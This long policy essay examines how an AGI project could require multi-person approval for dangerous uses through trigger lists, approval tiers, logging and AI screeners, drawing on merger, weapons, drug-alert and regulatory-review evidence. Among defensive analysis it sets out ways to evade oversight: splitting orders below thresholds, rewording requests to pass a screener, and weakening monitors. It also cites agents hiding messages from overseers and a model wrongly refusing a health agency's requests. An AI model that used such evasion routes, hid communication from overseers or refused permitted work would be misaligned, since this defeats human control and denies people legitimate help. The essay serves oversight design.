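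Breadth did play some part in the case, because a few mistaken refusals at a federal health agency helped to defeat two narrow restrictions on military use. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The government nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly. The appeals court counted Claude's refusal to answer an agency's researchers among the evidence that the department's fears were reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

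The department escaped the restrictions by removing the whole product rather than asking for an exemption for a particular operation, and the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use. A leader could escape an AGI trigger list tied to one model in the same way, by moving the government's work to another model. The triggers would need to apply to every system the state uses, and even then a leader who rejects any veto could resist them. Shortening the list would not satisfy that leader, but fewer officials would have a practical reason to take the leader's side.

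## What narrow lists leave open

A short list gives officials less reason to want exemptions, but it also lets the system do more work without the key holders' approval. The harm depends on whether dangerous requests fall outside the list by accident or because someone intended them to.

Suppose a list omits one kind of use, which accounts for 1 per cent of the grave mistakes officials make with the system. If nobody is trying to avoid the list, about 1 per cent of those mistakes will escape review. But a leader who plans to seize power and has read the list can choose the omitted kind every time. An AGI would make this easier, because the leader could ask it for a plan that uses nothing on the list. A secret list would be only a little safer, since the leader's staff would probably help to run the project. Anyone could also work out roughly what the list covered by noticing which requests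 had to wait for approval.

### How adaptation changes the example

The middle list in the invented example covers four of the five dangerous requests in an average month. Its writers might have got that figure by testing a draft against past incidents. But the people behind those incidents had no list to avoid, so the list may cover a smaller share of requests once people know what is on it.

Let a be the share of covered dangerous requests whose authors switch to an uncovered route. The number of dangerous uses stopped in a month becomes

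N × p × s × (1 − a) × d(L)

| Share who switch | Dangerous requests sent | Dangerous uses stopped | Dangerous uses that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The broad list leaves no route uncovered in this example, so it still stops 0.75 and does better than the middle list once more than about 77 per cent of people switch. This is a serious argument for long lists, because an exhausted key holder who sees every request may be more useful than an alert one whom plotters have learned to avoid. But people can also adapt to a broad list, by disguising a dangerous request as one of the 4,000 harmless ones.

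The table also assumes that the uncovered route works as well as the covered one. If three of the four people switch to routes that succeed only half the time, about 2.7 dangerous uses succeed in a month instead of 4.2. A list can therefore be worth having even when plotters avoid it, if the routes it leaves open are slow or unreliable.

### Mergers below a reporting threshold

American merger law offers a natural experiment in what people do when a list gets shorter. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify two federal agencies and wait, usually for up to 30 days, before completing it. The threshold stayed at $15 million for decades, so it covered more and more deals. The Federal Trade Commission (2001) counted 1,529 reported transactions in the 1991 fiscal year and 4,926 in 2000. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million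 from February 2001, and notifications fell by 70 per cent.

The law on which mergers were legal did not change, and the agencies could still challenge a small merger if they heard of it. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) asked whether companies behaved differently once they no longer had to report. He compared deals of a size that required a report only before 2001 with deals large enough to require one throughout, and within each group he compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Regulators mostly worry about mergers between competitors, so if fear of review had been holding companies back, these mergers should have increased only among the newly exempt deals.

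Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other mergers of the same size. There was no such divergence among the larger deals. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over the following ten years.

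*New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) accepted that the new threshold had increased merger activity but objected to the suggestion that the extra mergers did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, which often covers far more than a real market. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the coded industry was at least 100 times the size of the market affected. Regulators also blocked very few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and nine after it, so the data could not show whether harmful deals had escaped. Before the change, some companies may have avoided harmless mergers for fear that regulators would block them by mistake. Wollmann himself wrote that his findings did not settle where the threshold should be, partly because exemptions free officials to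 work on other cases.

Later research found more signs of harm. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* found that exempt mergers of dialysis clinics almost completely avoided enforcement and worsened patients' care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found 28 to 45 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold. Buyers of private companies can keep the official price down by offering the seller other benefits, such as a seat on the board.

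A publicly traded company's price is much harder to manipulate. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, found no cluster of mergers involving such companies below the reporting threshold. Even so, companies that merged just below the threshold cut research and investment more than those that merged just above it. Companies cut more after unreported mergers they made before their first reported one than after those they made later. Dealing with regulators once may have made companies more careful about mergers they did not have to report.

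Companies also revealed less. The parties did not publish the price in about 60 per cent of the 123,000 mergers that Wollmann examined in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. These deals increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to the others after the threshold rose. Wollmann attributes this at least partly to companies wanting to avoid attention.

The most useful finding for a trigger list is that review can deter people from making requests in the first place. In 2020, the agencies investigated only 169 of 1,637 reported mergers, yet the reporting requirement seems to have discouraged some companies from attempting a merger. The invented example counts only the requests that a key holder refuses, so it leaves out dangerous requests that people were deterred from submitting. A trigger might therefore be more useful than its detection rate suggests, at least until people learn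 that the key holders approve requests without checking them.

The experiment cannot show how many plotters would switch to uses that are not on the list. A company that buys a rival for $49 million gets nearly everything it wanted from a $51 million deal. A leader kept away from the army, however, might have to settle for a slower plan. But a leader with an AGI would also have more help finding a way around the approval requirement than most companies had in 2001.

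Triggers that depend on a number are especially easy to avoid. If orders to more than 100 armed drones need approval, a leader can split an order to 120 drones into two orders to 60. Merger rules limit this trick by generally adding a buyer's earlier purchases of the same company to the new one. A weapons trigger could likewise count all the drones under one person's orders that week, which would catch the split orders without sending the key holders many more harmless requests.

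### Routes to power that a list of grave acts would miss

A government might limit the list to obviously grave acts, such as commanding large numbers of armed robots, producing a model without guardrails or planning the arrest of opposition leaders. Forethought's report on coups describes several uses outside this list that could also help someone take or keep power.

**Political strategy and persuasion.** In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state has sole access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides through finely targeted messages. He then watches the population, sues opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, which gives him grounds for emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. A list of grave acts might require approval for the cyberattack, but by then he has won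 the elections.

To catch the earlier steps, a trigger would have to cover advice on winning votes, managing allies and changing public opinion. Speeches, budget negotiations and vaccination campaigns all need such advice, so most of the work of a prime minister's office would require the key holders' approval. A narrower trigger could cover only work for a political party, although Forethought would prefer that government systems not serve partisan interests at all. That trigger would miss an incumbent who asked when to announce a popular tax cut, since tax cuts are government business.

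**Legal loopholes.** A leader could ask the system to search every statute for powers that could be used in new ways. A trigger for this would have to cover requests to find legal authority for something the legislature has not expressly approved. Government lawyers look for such authority whenever a ministry starts a new programme. Limiting the trigger to questions about election dates, term limits, emergency powers and the jurisdiction of courts would catch much less routine work. But the most useful loophole might be in a law outside those subjects, such as one on flood relief or postal contracts.

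**Research into software weaknesses.** A rule requiring approval to look for software weaknesses would cover attackers and defenders alike. If a ministry had the system scan 1,000 programs a month, those scans alone would generate four times as many requests as the key holder in the example can read with care. Waiting for approval would also delay the work that Forethought most wants done early, which is securing AI projects, armies and the bodies that oversee them. The project could instead require approval only for breaking into a computer that the requester's office does not run. Few defenders need to do that, so there would be few false alarms. But a leader could still use the system to find a weakness without approval, then have somebody else exploit it with ordinary software.

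**General-purpose factories.** Triggers look more promising for factories, which are few and take time to build. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company's chief executive has a huge base of factories and robots, and uses them to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. A project could require approval when somebody plans an automated plant that could quickly switch to weapons, and again before the plant makes a new kind of product, but not for every change to a production line. This might mean a few dozen requests a year, depending on how often products change. The size above which a plant needs approval would have to be low, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

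**Conduct spread over many sessions.** A leader's office might ask on Monday which units guard the capital, on Wednesday which of their officers have debts, and the following week how to retire an officer early. Each question is ordinary personnel work. Forethought warns that some misuse may become visible only across many sessions, and a trigger applied to one request at a time cannot catch it.

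A trigger for suspicious combinations of requests would have to search a very large number of them, since 10,000 requests form almost 50 million pairs and a plot could involve dozens of requests. Software would have to pick out the few combinations worth reading and send each to the key holders as a single case. Selective use of the law would also have to be judged across many requests. Governments often have powers they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour could let a leader have every opponent's taxes audited. Any one audit might be proper, so the key holders would need to see how the office had chosen all its targets.

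A longer list would therefore help with some of these gaps much more than others. For factories and break-ins, a trigger can cover most of the danger with a modest number of false alarms. Political advice and legal research are so close to the daily work of government that any trigger wide enough to cover them would probably exhaust the key holders with requests. For those uses, a project would need other safeguards, such as reviewing logs afterward.

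### The Pentagon's list for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department already requires several officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three officials to each approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must approve it again before operational use, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A substantially modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again.

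Four categories do not need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects rather than people;
- similar weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

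These exemptions cover many cases where waiting for a human decision could be fatal, or where the weapon is unlikely to kill anyone. The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Those are large omissions for an AGI project, because an AI system that broke into another country's weapons, ran a fleet of unarmed drones or planned a campaign for human soldiers would need no approval under the directive.

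Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirement in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called such waivers a significant loophole. A leader planning a coup might well declare an emergency to get one.

In 2019, seven years after the list was introduced, a spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. The merger evidence suggests a third explanation, that designers may have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets partly to avoid the review. If so, the list influenced weapon design without producing any requests for review.

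Such a design could also be classed as semi-autonomous while being capable of acting fully autonomously. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons this way on the basis of doctrine alone. The exemption then depends on soldiers following instructions about how to use the weapon, and a commander could change those instructions much faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt category without approval, but somebody would have to notice the violation and object.

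Even weapons that pass both reviews remain a risk if one person can command thousands of them. The three officials approve a type of weapon, not the orders it later receives. They also all belong to the executive branch, so their consent is a weak check on a president. The directive was designed to prevent weapons from attacking the wrong targets, so a state that copied its list for AGI would still lack a defence against coups.

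The directive's approvals, exemptions or waiver may soon change, if they have not already. The directive was still the department's main policy on the subject in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered an update. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and was still pending when Tan wrote in late July.

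Other changes in 2026 point towards greater use of autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes new targeting doctrine that was approved in April without public disclosure. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to the report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons. Congress may put such rules into law, and a statute would be harder to withdraw than a directive.

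### A trigger for anything that threatens the constitution

Drafters could add a catch-all trigger for any use that could weaken a constitutional check on the executive, instead of trying to foresee every route. The trigger would cover the search for loopholes, the audits of opponents and methods that nobody has yet imagined. It would also make it harder for plotters to adapt, because they could no longer read the list and be confident of finding a route that doesn't need approval.

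Honest governments often try to change the limits on their own power. They propose court reforms, redraw electoral districts, appeal against judgments and postpone local elections after floods. Their opponents regularly call such plans an attack on democracy, and are sometimes right. Forethought's post on policy ideas suggests forbidding government AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order, but says it would be challenging to assess whether a use does so.

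The same wording could therefore produce very different workloads. Suppose adding a catch-all to the middle list brings in the fifth dangerous request. If officials interpret it strictly and it adds 40 harmless requests a month, the key holder still has fewer than 250 to read and stops four dangerous uses instead of 3.2. If they interpret it loosely and it adds 1,500, her detection rate falls to about 55 per cent, assuming the same straight-line decline as before, and she stops only 2.7. She stops more dangerous uses with the catch-all than without it as long as it adds fewer than about 970 harmless requests a month.

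Merger control shows how a catch-all can end up in court. In March 2021, the European Commission encouraged national authorities to refer deals to it, even when they fell below national thresholds, if they affected trade between member states and threatened competition. It used this approach to block Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, from buying Grail, which develops cancer tests. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to take the case. The leader of an AGI project could also argue in court that a catch-all did not apply. If work could proceed during the dispute, the leader might have enough time to finish it before the court ruled.

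Vagueness also gives power to whoever interprets the words. Forethought's report finds dangers in training AI systems to follow the intentions of a rule's author, the judgments of a committee or their own reading of the text. An author could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal, a committee whose rulings the systems always obeyed could stage a coup itself, and a system that relied on the text could accept an unforeseen loophole. Key holders with a catch-all would have a milder version of the committee's power. They could block a lawful tax reform by calling it a threat to the constitution, and a leader's complaints about such obstruction would sometimes be justified.

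Applying the catch-all only to the offices best placed to seize power would limit both the load and the disputes. Suppose the head of government, the ministers and the senior commanders together make 300 of the 10,000 monthly requests that the middle list does not already cover, including the fifth dangerous one. Even if the key holder had to read all 300, she would have about 500 requests a month and would still catch about 76 per cent of the dangerous ones, or 3.8 a month, compared with 3.2 under the middle list alone.

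The catch-all's advantage would be larger if people had adapted to the middle list. If three of the four people whose requests that list covers had switched to uncovered routes, it would stop only 0.8 dangerous uses, whereas the catch-all would bring the three back under review if they worked in senior offices. These figures are probably optimistic, because a clever legal memorandum is harder to recognise as dangerous than a request for a model without guardrails. Limiting the catch-all to senior offices also creates a new gap, since a minister could have a junior official in another department make the request. The trigger would have to cover requests made on a senior official's behalf, and the key holders would need a way to find out who was behind each request.

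## Matching the level of approval to the stakes

A catch-all trigger limited to senior offices focuses the key holders' attention on the people best placed to seize power. A project can similarly sort uses into approval tiers, which set the level of scrutiny for each use by how much harm it could do. The tiers can cover a great many uses while requiring several people's approval only for those that could do the most harm.

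Suppose that, of the 204 requests that need approval each month under the middle list, 150 need one approver, 50 need two and four need three. The approvers then do 262 reviews a month, compared with 408 if every request needed two approvers. Suppose also that four of the requests are dangerous, and that one of these needs one approver, two need two and one needs three. If each approver independently detects 80 per cent of dangers and any of them can block a request, they stop an average of 3.71 dangerous uses a month, compared with 3.2 if every request needed one approver and 3.84 if every request needed two.

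The tiers provide four-fifths of the benefit of a universal second approver with little more than a quarter of the extra reading. But this works only if most of the dangerous requests are in the upper tiers. If all four dangerous requests were in the group with one approver, the extra approvals in the other tiers would not stop any of them.

### Six tiers and where uses belong

| Tier | What happens | Example |
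|---|---|---|
| Logging only | The system does the work and keeps a record | Answering tax enquiries |
| Logging with later review | The system does the work, and a reviewer may read the record soon afterwards | Training a small model with a secret loyalty, so that researchers can learn to detect one |
| One approver | An official outside the requesting office must agree first | Scanning another ministry's network for weaknesses |
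| Two independent approvers | Two people must agree, each without knowing the other's answer | Producing a model without guardrails to test the government's networks |
| Several bodies | Separate institutions must agree, including at least one outside the executive, such as a court or a legislative committee | Giving a large force of autonomous weapons a new strategic objective |
| Prohibition | Nobody can approve the use | Sending autonomous weapons against the country's own citizens |

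Four considerations can help decide how much approval a use needs. The first is reversibility, which depends on whether somebody would discover the harm before it became permanent. Officials can correct a wrong tax letter weeks later. Researchers can delete a small model with a secret loyalty if it stays on isolated computers and a reviewer reads the log within a few days. But a thief could take only minutes to copy a model that writes attack code, and nobody could recall the copies, so this use needs approval beforehand.

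Scale also matters, whether in people affected, machines controlled or computing power used. A scan of one ministry's network might need one approver, while a scan of every network in the country should need more. Another factor is coercive power, the ability to arrest, injure or threaten people, or to hold off anyone who tries to intervene. It is the main reason a new objective for an autonomous force should need close to the highest level of approval, while one for a fleet of postal vans could need much less.

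The last consideration is the effect on the overseers, who are the courts, legislators, auditors and key holders who could correct a mistake. A network scan would move up two tiers if its target were the supreme court. A request to delete a week of the project's logs would involve no weapons and very little computing power, but it could prevent anyone from discovering what happened that week. If the project averaged the four considerations, that request would be placed near the lowest tier. It would be safer to set the tier by the most worrying consideration, even though more requests would then need a higher level of approval.

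The prohibition in the table comes from Forethought's report on coups, which tentatively suggests a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could still fight foreign invaders or hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down a human insurrection. A ban suits this case because a government can leave that task to people. It also spares the key holders having to refuse a leader during an emergency, when refusing would be hardest.

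### Proposals for graduated approval

Forethought suggests that larger changes in the strategic objectives of autonomous forces could need more approvers than smaller ones. It also suggests more approvers and closer review for AI research that uses a lot of computing power, because this research is more likely to produce a powerful model that lacks guardrails or has a secret loyalty nobody else can detect. The report gives no thresholds for either.

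Its option of allowing dual-use research by default belongs in the tier where uses are reviewed afterward. Reviewers could check the log for uses that don't fit a person's official duties. For example, an engineer on a team that studies secret loyalties has an obvious reason to train a model with one, but the president's chief of staff does not.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed system for graduated approval. It proposes binding AI agents to legal instruments that software can enforce. A check outside the agent examines each legally significant act before it happens and can allow it, refuse it, pass it to another control system or escalate it to a responsible person. That person writes most of the rules in advance, so only cases that the rules leave open or reserve for human judgement need a decision at the time.

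The rules also set a rate of escalation. If too many requests arrive, the rules either narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. The invented example suggests that narrowing works much better, since a second approver adds little when both are overloaded. Narrowing reduces the number of requests, but it also stops legitimate work and so creates pressure for exemptions.

Blycha and colleagues would divide the digital credential for certain acts among several parties. Each party's software releases its share only after its own check has allowed the act, which cannot go ahead until enough shares are combined. A commander and a legal officer could each hold a share for a particular class of attack. A leader could not waive the second approval by telephone, because the weapon would not respond without it. But both officers would normally belong to the executive, so the tier that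 requires approval from several bodies would also need a share held outside the executive. The researchers plan simulations to measure how much their design reduces unlawful acts, and acknowledge that it cannot control how well a person evaluates a request.

Companies already use simpler tiers for commercial agents. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's guidance on AI agents calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set.

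Many developers also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense when the main worry is that the agent will make a mistake, but less sense when the worry is that an AGI project's leader will misuse the agent. An agent that has carried out 10,000 orders perfectly would presumably carry out an order to help with a coup just as well.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity

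Researchers have tested whether people respond better to warnings when the most serious ones stand out. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals whose prescribing systems warned about drug interactions. Clinicians at the hospital that sorted warnings by severity accepted 100 per cent of the most severe ones, compared with 34 per cent at the hospital that didn't, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

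One would expect a rate of exactly 100 per cent if the system made these warnings "hard stops", which a prescriber cannot override. In that case the rate would not measure attention. The result for moderately severe warnings is more informative. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of them at the hospital with tiers and 10 per cent at the other, though other differences between the two hospitals could explain the gap.

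Tiers made much less difference in outpatient prescribing. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a newsletter for hospitals, contrasts Paterno's result with a study by Isaac and colleagues (2009), in which clinicians accepted about 10 per cent of high-severity interaction alerts and 7 per cent of the others. More than 60 per cent of the alerts were in the high-severity group, which may explain why the label had so little effect. An AGI project that put most of its requests in the top tier could expect its tiers to have similarly little effect.

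In two randomised trials published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested hospital warnings that were harder to dismiss, for drugs that interact with the blood thinner warfarin. In one trial, a new alert that required prescribers to respond worked no better than a standard commercial one. Prescribers dropped the drug after 25 per cent of the new alerts and 28 per cent of the standard ones. The other trial used a near-hard stop, which got the desired response 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group, but the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had received treatment late.

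Requiring the key holder to complete an extra form may do little. A real barrier can work but still do harm, so the highest approval tiers for AGI would need a quick way to approve urgent legitimate uses.

Hospitals can also show minor warnings without interrupting the doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive* describes research on 4,077 pairs of drugs that had generated 158,794 alerts in six months. An expert panel chose 33 kinds of interaction whose alerts did not need to interrupt the doctor, and these accounted for 36 per cent of the alerts at one institution. The rough equivalent for AGI is moving a use from approval to logging.

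*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) examined a bigger change, comparing the five months before a hospital switched off a whole class of alerts with the five months after. As with the pharmacists' falling override rate, a higher acceptance rate afterwards would not by itself show that staff were paying more attention.

There is also no agreement on how many severity levels a hospital's drug warnings should have or what to call them, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. One expert consulted for that work argued that if a safer drug is easily available, doctors should accept less risk and the warning should count as more severe. An AGI project could borrow this idea. A request to build a secret loyalty into a large model should move up a tier if a small model would serve the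 research just as well.

### When the White House reviewed fewer rules

American regulation offers a larger test of selective review. From 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small unit of the White House's budget office, reviewed nearly every rule that executive agencies wanted to issue. In September 1993, Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12866, which limited review to "significant" rules. These include rules that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, conflict with another agency's actions, materially change the budgetary effects of benefits, grants or loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues.

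The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2003 that the number of reviews had fallen from between 2,000 and 3,000 a year to between 500 and 700. The share of reviewed rules that changed during review rose, but reviewers may not have been taking more care, because the minor rules they stopped reviewing might have seldom needed changes. The reviewing office's staff had also shrunk since 1981, so the time available for each rule grew less than the drop in reviews suggests.

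Reviewing fewer rules did not guarantee faster reviews. Curtis Copeland, who studied the office for a federal advisory body, reported in 2013 that reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011 but 79 days in 2012. Officials told him that one reason was concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before that year's election. Key holders could also delay approvals for political ends, even if a short list kept their workload light.

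The order's basic design has outlasted five changes of president. Joe Biden raised the economic threshold to $200 million in 2023, but Donald Trump revoked that change in January 2025. A fixed threshold covers more rules as prices rise, and this one is the same in 2026 as it was in 1993, although prices have more than doubled. In February 2025, Trump also extended review to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wanted deregulation, and that October his budget office set a 28-day target for reviewing most deregulatory actions. An AGI project's leader might similarly create a faster route for favoured requests, so changing the tiers should require at least as much approval as the most serious use the change would affect.

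The 1993 change shows that a government can cut the volume of central review by about three-quarters and keep the system going for decades. Nobody knows what reviewers would have found in the rules that went unreviewed, so we can't tell from this case whether the lack of review made those rules worse.

### What logging adds

In the invented example, the key holder receives 204 requests each month under the middle list. The broad list covers another 3,801, including the fifth dangerous request. With tiers, the project can log these extra requests and have somebody read a random 5 per cent of them, or about 190.

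Random review adds very little. The dangerous request has a 5 per cent chance of being selected, and a reviewer who detects 80 per cent of dangers would therefore catch 0.04 more a month, or about one every two years, after the use has already gone ahead. If the key holder did the review herself, it would do more harm than good. She would have about 394 requests to read, and on the straight-line assumption her detection rate would fall to about 77.5 per cent. She would then stop about 0.1 fewer of the dangerous uses on the middle list each month, which is more than the 0.04 she gained.

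Targeted review is more promising. If the reviewers could choose 190 requests so that the dangerous one had a 60 per cent chance of being included, they would detect an average of 0.48 a month, 12 times as many. They could look for people acting outside their duties, unusually large amounts of computing power, or a series of requests about the same military unit.

Random review is more likely to catch a long campaign than a single act. Suppose a plot takes 20 logged requests, each with a 5 per cent chance of review, and a reviewer has a one-in-five chance of spotting a problem in each request they read. The chance that at least one is caught is about 18 per cent. A junior official who expected to stay subject to the law might find that risk too high, but a leader who expected to control the courts by the time anyone read the log would care much less.

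A log that the leader cannot alter can also help investigators later, as the FBI's files did. Where access to a powerful capability is restricted, Forethought recommends sharing the logs with several trusted parties, which could include auditors and legislators from more than one political party. Keeping 3,801 extra records a month would cost little, but if nobody reads them, they could falsely reassure legislators, as could a long list full of exemptions.

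### Letting software choose what people see

AI could read every request and pick out those a person should review. Suppose an AI screener examines the 9,796 requests that the middle list does not send to the key holder. It flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones and has a 50 per cent chance of flagging the fifth dangerous one. The key holder then has about 302 requests to read, and she stops about 3.6 dangerous uses a month instead of 3.2.

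The gain could be larger, since Anthropic's automated screener blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its experiment. But a leader's staff could rewrite a request until it passed, especially if they had a copy of the screener to practise on.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, lists among its concerns that AI agents could overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. An organisation that runs every agent can apply controls to the whole system. A state AGI project would be able to do this, but its leader could also weaken the controls across the whole system. The report does not examine cases in which the people in charge break the agreed rules.

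Blycha and colleagues propose a safeguard that would limit the damage from a corrupted screener. Their software learns from past human decisions and may restrict an agent, escalate a request or ask for another approval, but it may never permit something that the written rules forbid. If an AGI project applied the same principle and a leader made the screener ignore the leader's own office, the project would lose only the extra 0.4 detections a month. If the screener could also take requests off the list, the same change could let through every dangerous request from that office.

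Even if the screener can only add requests to those needing approval, the leader could still defeat the key holders, for example by making it too sensitive. If it flagged 4,000 harmless requests a month, it would exhaust the key holders just as the broad list does. Having it flag only the most suspicious requests, up to a cap of, say, 100 a month, would prevent this.

Blycha and colleagues would let the software learn from a person's approvals. When she consistently approves a class of act, the software could propose a permanent change to the rules, and once she approves that change, such acts would no longer need a decision. This would remove many false alarms, but a key holder who approves requests without checking them also produces a record of consistent approval, so her inattention could lead to an exemption. Before making any such change, an AGI project could require somebody who had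 not approved the past requests to review them.

Blycha and colleagues suggest running the screener on a different model from the agent, citing research in which language models favoured their own outputs when acting as judges and AI agents passed messages hidden from an overseer. Using a different model may be difficult for a centralised project because, as Forethought points out, other developers might not have one of similar ability. A weaker outside model could still check simple facts, such as who made a request, how much computing power it needed and which systems it would reach.

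Forethought says that security measures must withstand even the most senior insiders. For early uses of AI in defensive and offensive hacking, it also wants strong arguments that nobody could compromise the monitoring system, even with hacking abilities that the AI has only just acquired. In an AGI project, the leader alone should therefore not be able to retrain the screener, change its threshold or intercept its warnings. Such changes directly affect the overseers, so they belong in the tier that requires approval from several bodies. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent parties if somebody asks for help with a coup, which would let warnings bypass the leader's office.

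### Pressure to choose a lower tier

An office that wants an answer today has good reason to describe its request as routine. Suppose that, as a result, one in ten of the dangerous requests that should go to the key holder is only logged. She then stops 2.88 a month instead of 3.2, and random review of the log catches less than 0.02 a month of those she misses. The net loss is more than seven times what random review of the whole log was adding.

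Executive Order 12866 has a partial remedy. Agencies list the rules they are planning and say which ones they consider significant, but the White House office has ten working days to overrule them. An AGI project could likewise let key holders see short descriptions of requests in the tier below theirs and move some of them up for their own approval. This would work for a few dozen requests a month but not for 3,801.

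In *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (2014), the law professors Mendelson and Wiener catalogued the ways an agency might avoid review by OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. They argued that some forms of avoidance were less likely than critics had supposed, because agencies deal with that office repeatedly and it can respond when it catches them. An official who will need the same people's approval again next month has a similar reason to be honest with them. The argument is weakest for somebody planning to seize power, who may need to deceive them only once.

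Honest officials, too, will avoid a higher tier if approval there is much harder to get than in the tier below. Suppose research using up to 1,000 AI chips needs one approver, who answers in a day, while anything larger needs several bodies, which take six weeks. A team that wants 1,100 chips will probably settle for 1,000 or split the work in two. Requests will then cluster just below the threshold, as company mergers did, and a dishonest request will look like the others there.

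An intermediate tier with two approvers would make the jump smaller, and counting related requests together would catch projects that were split to stay below the line. The project could also send a random tenth of the requests just below the line to the tier above. If 40 requests clustered there each month, the several bodies would review four more, which would double the top group's load in the earlier example. Faster decisions at the top would help without adding requests, because a team that could get an answer from all the bodies in three days would have much less reason to stay below the line.

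## Finding out whether the list is too broad or too narrow

Suppose that after a year of multi-key control, the project's records show that the key holders approved 97 per cent of requests. As with a hospital's override rate, you can't tell from that figure alone whether anyone was paying attention. If three in a batch of 100 requests were dangerous, a careful key holder might approve 97 per cent by refusing exactly those three. A careless one might approve the same share by refusing three at random, and would catch on average one dangerous request in every 11 such batches.

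As with hospital alerts, finding out whether the list is too broad or too narrow means judging individual decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who most often overrode drug-interaction warnings at a group of American primary-care practices. It found 68 per cent of the 496 overrides appropriate. Even these prescribers were usually right to override a warning, but nearly a third of the overrides reviewed put patients at greater risk.

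An outside reviewer could re-examine a sample of the key holders' approvals in the same way. This would catch gross carelessness, but it is slow when dangerous requests are rare. On the middle list in the invented example, a key holder who detects 80 per cent of dangerous requests approves fewer than one a month, among nearly 200 approvals. A sample of 50 of those approvals would usually include no dangerous ones.

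### Measures of the key holders' work

Counting the requests each key holder receives shows whether careful review is possible. A daily count is more useful than a monthly one, because 204 requests spread over a month leave far more time to review each one than 204 that arrive in the week before a budget. The count doesn't establish how many requests are too many. Even in hospitals, the best number of alerts is unknown, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*.

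The same paper cites a health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours in total, or just under five seconds each. Time per decision can expose the worst cases, since nobody can read a 20-page request in 40 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the approver may have left the file open while doing something else.

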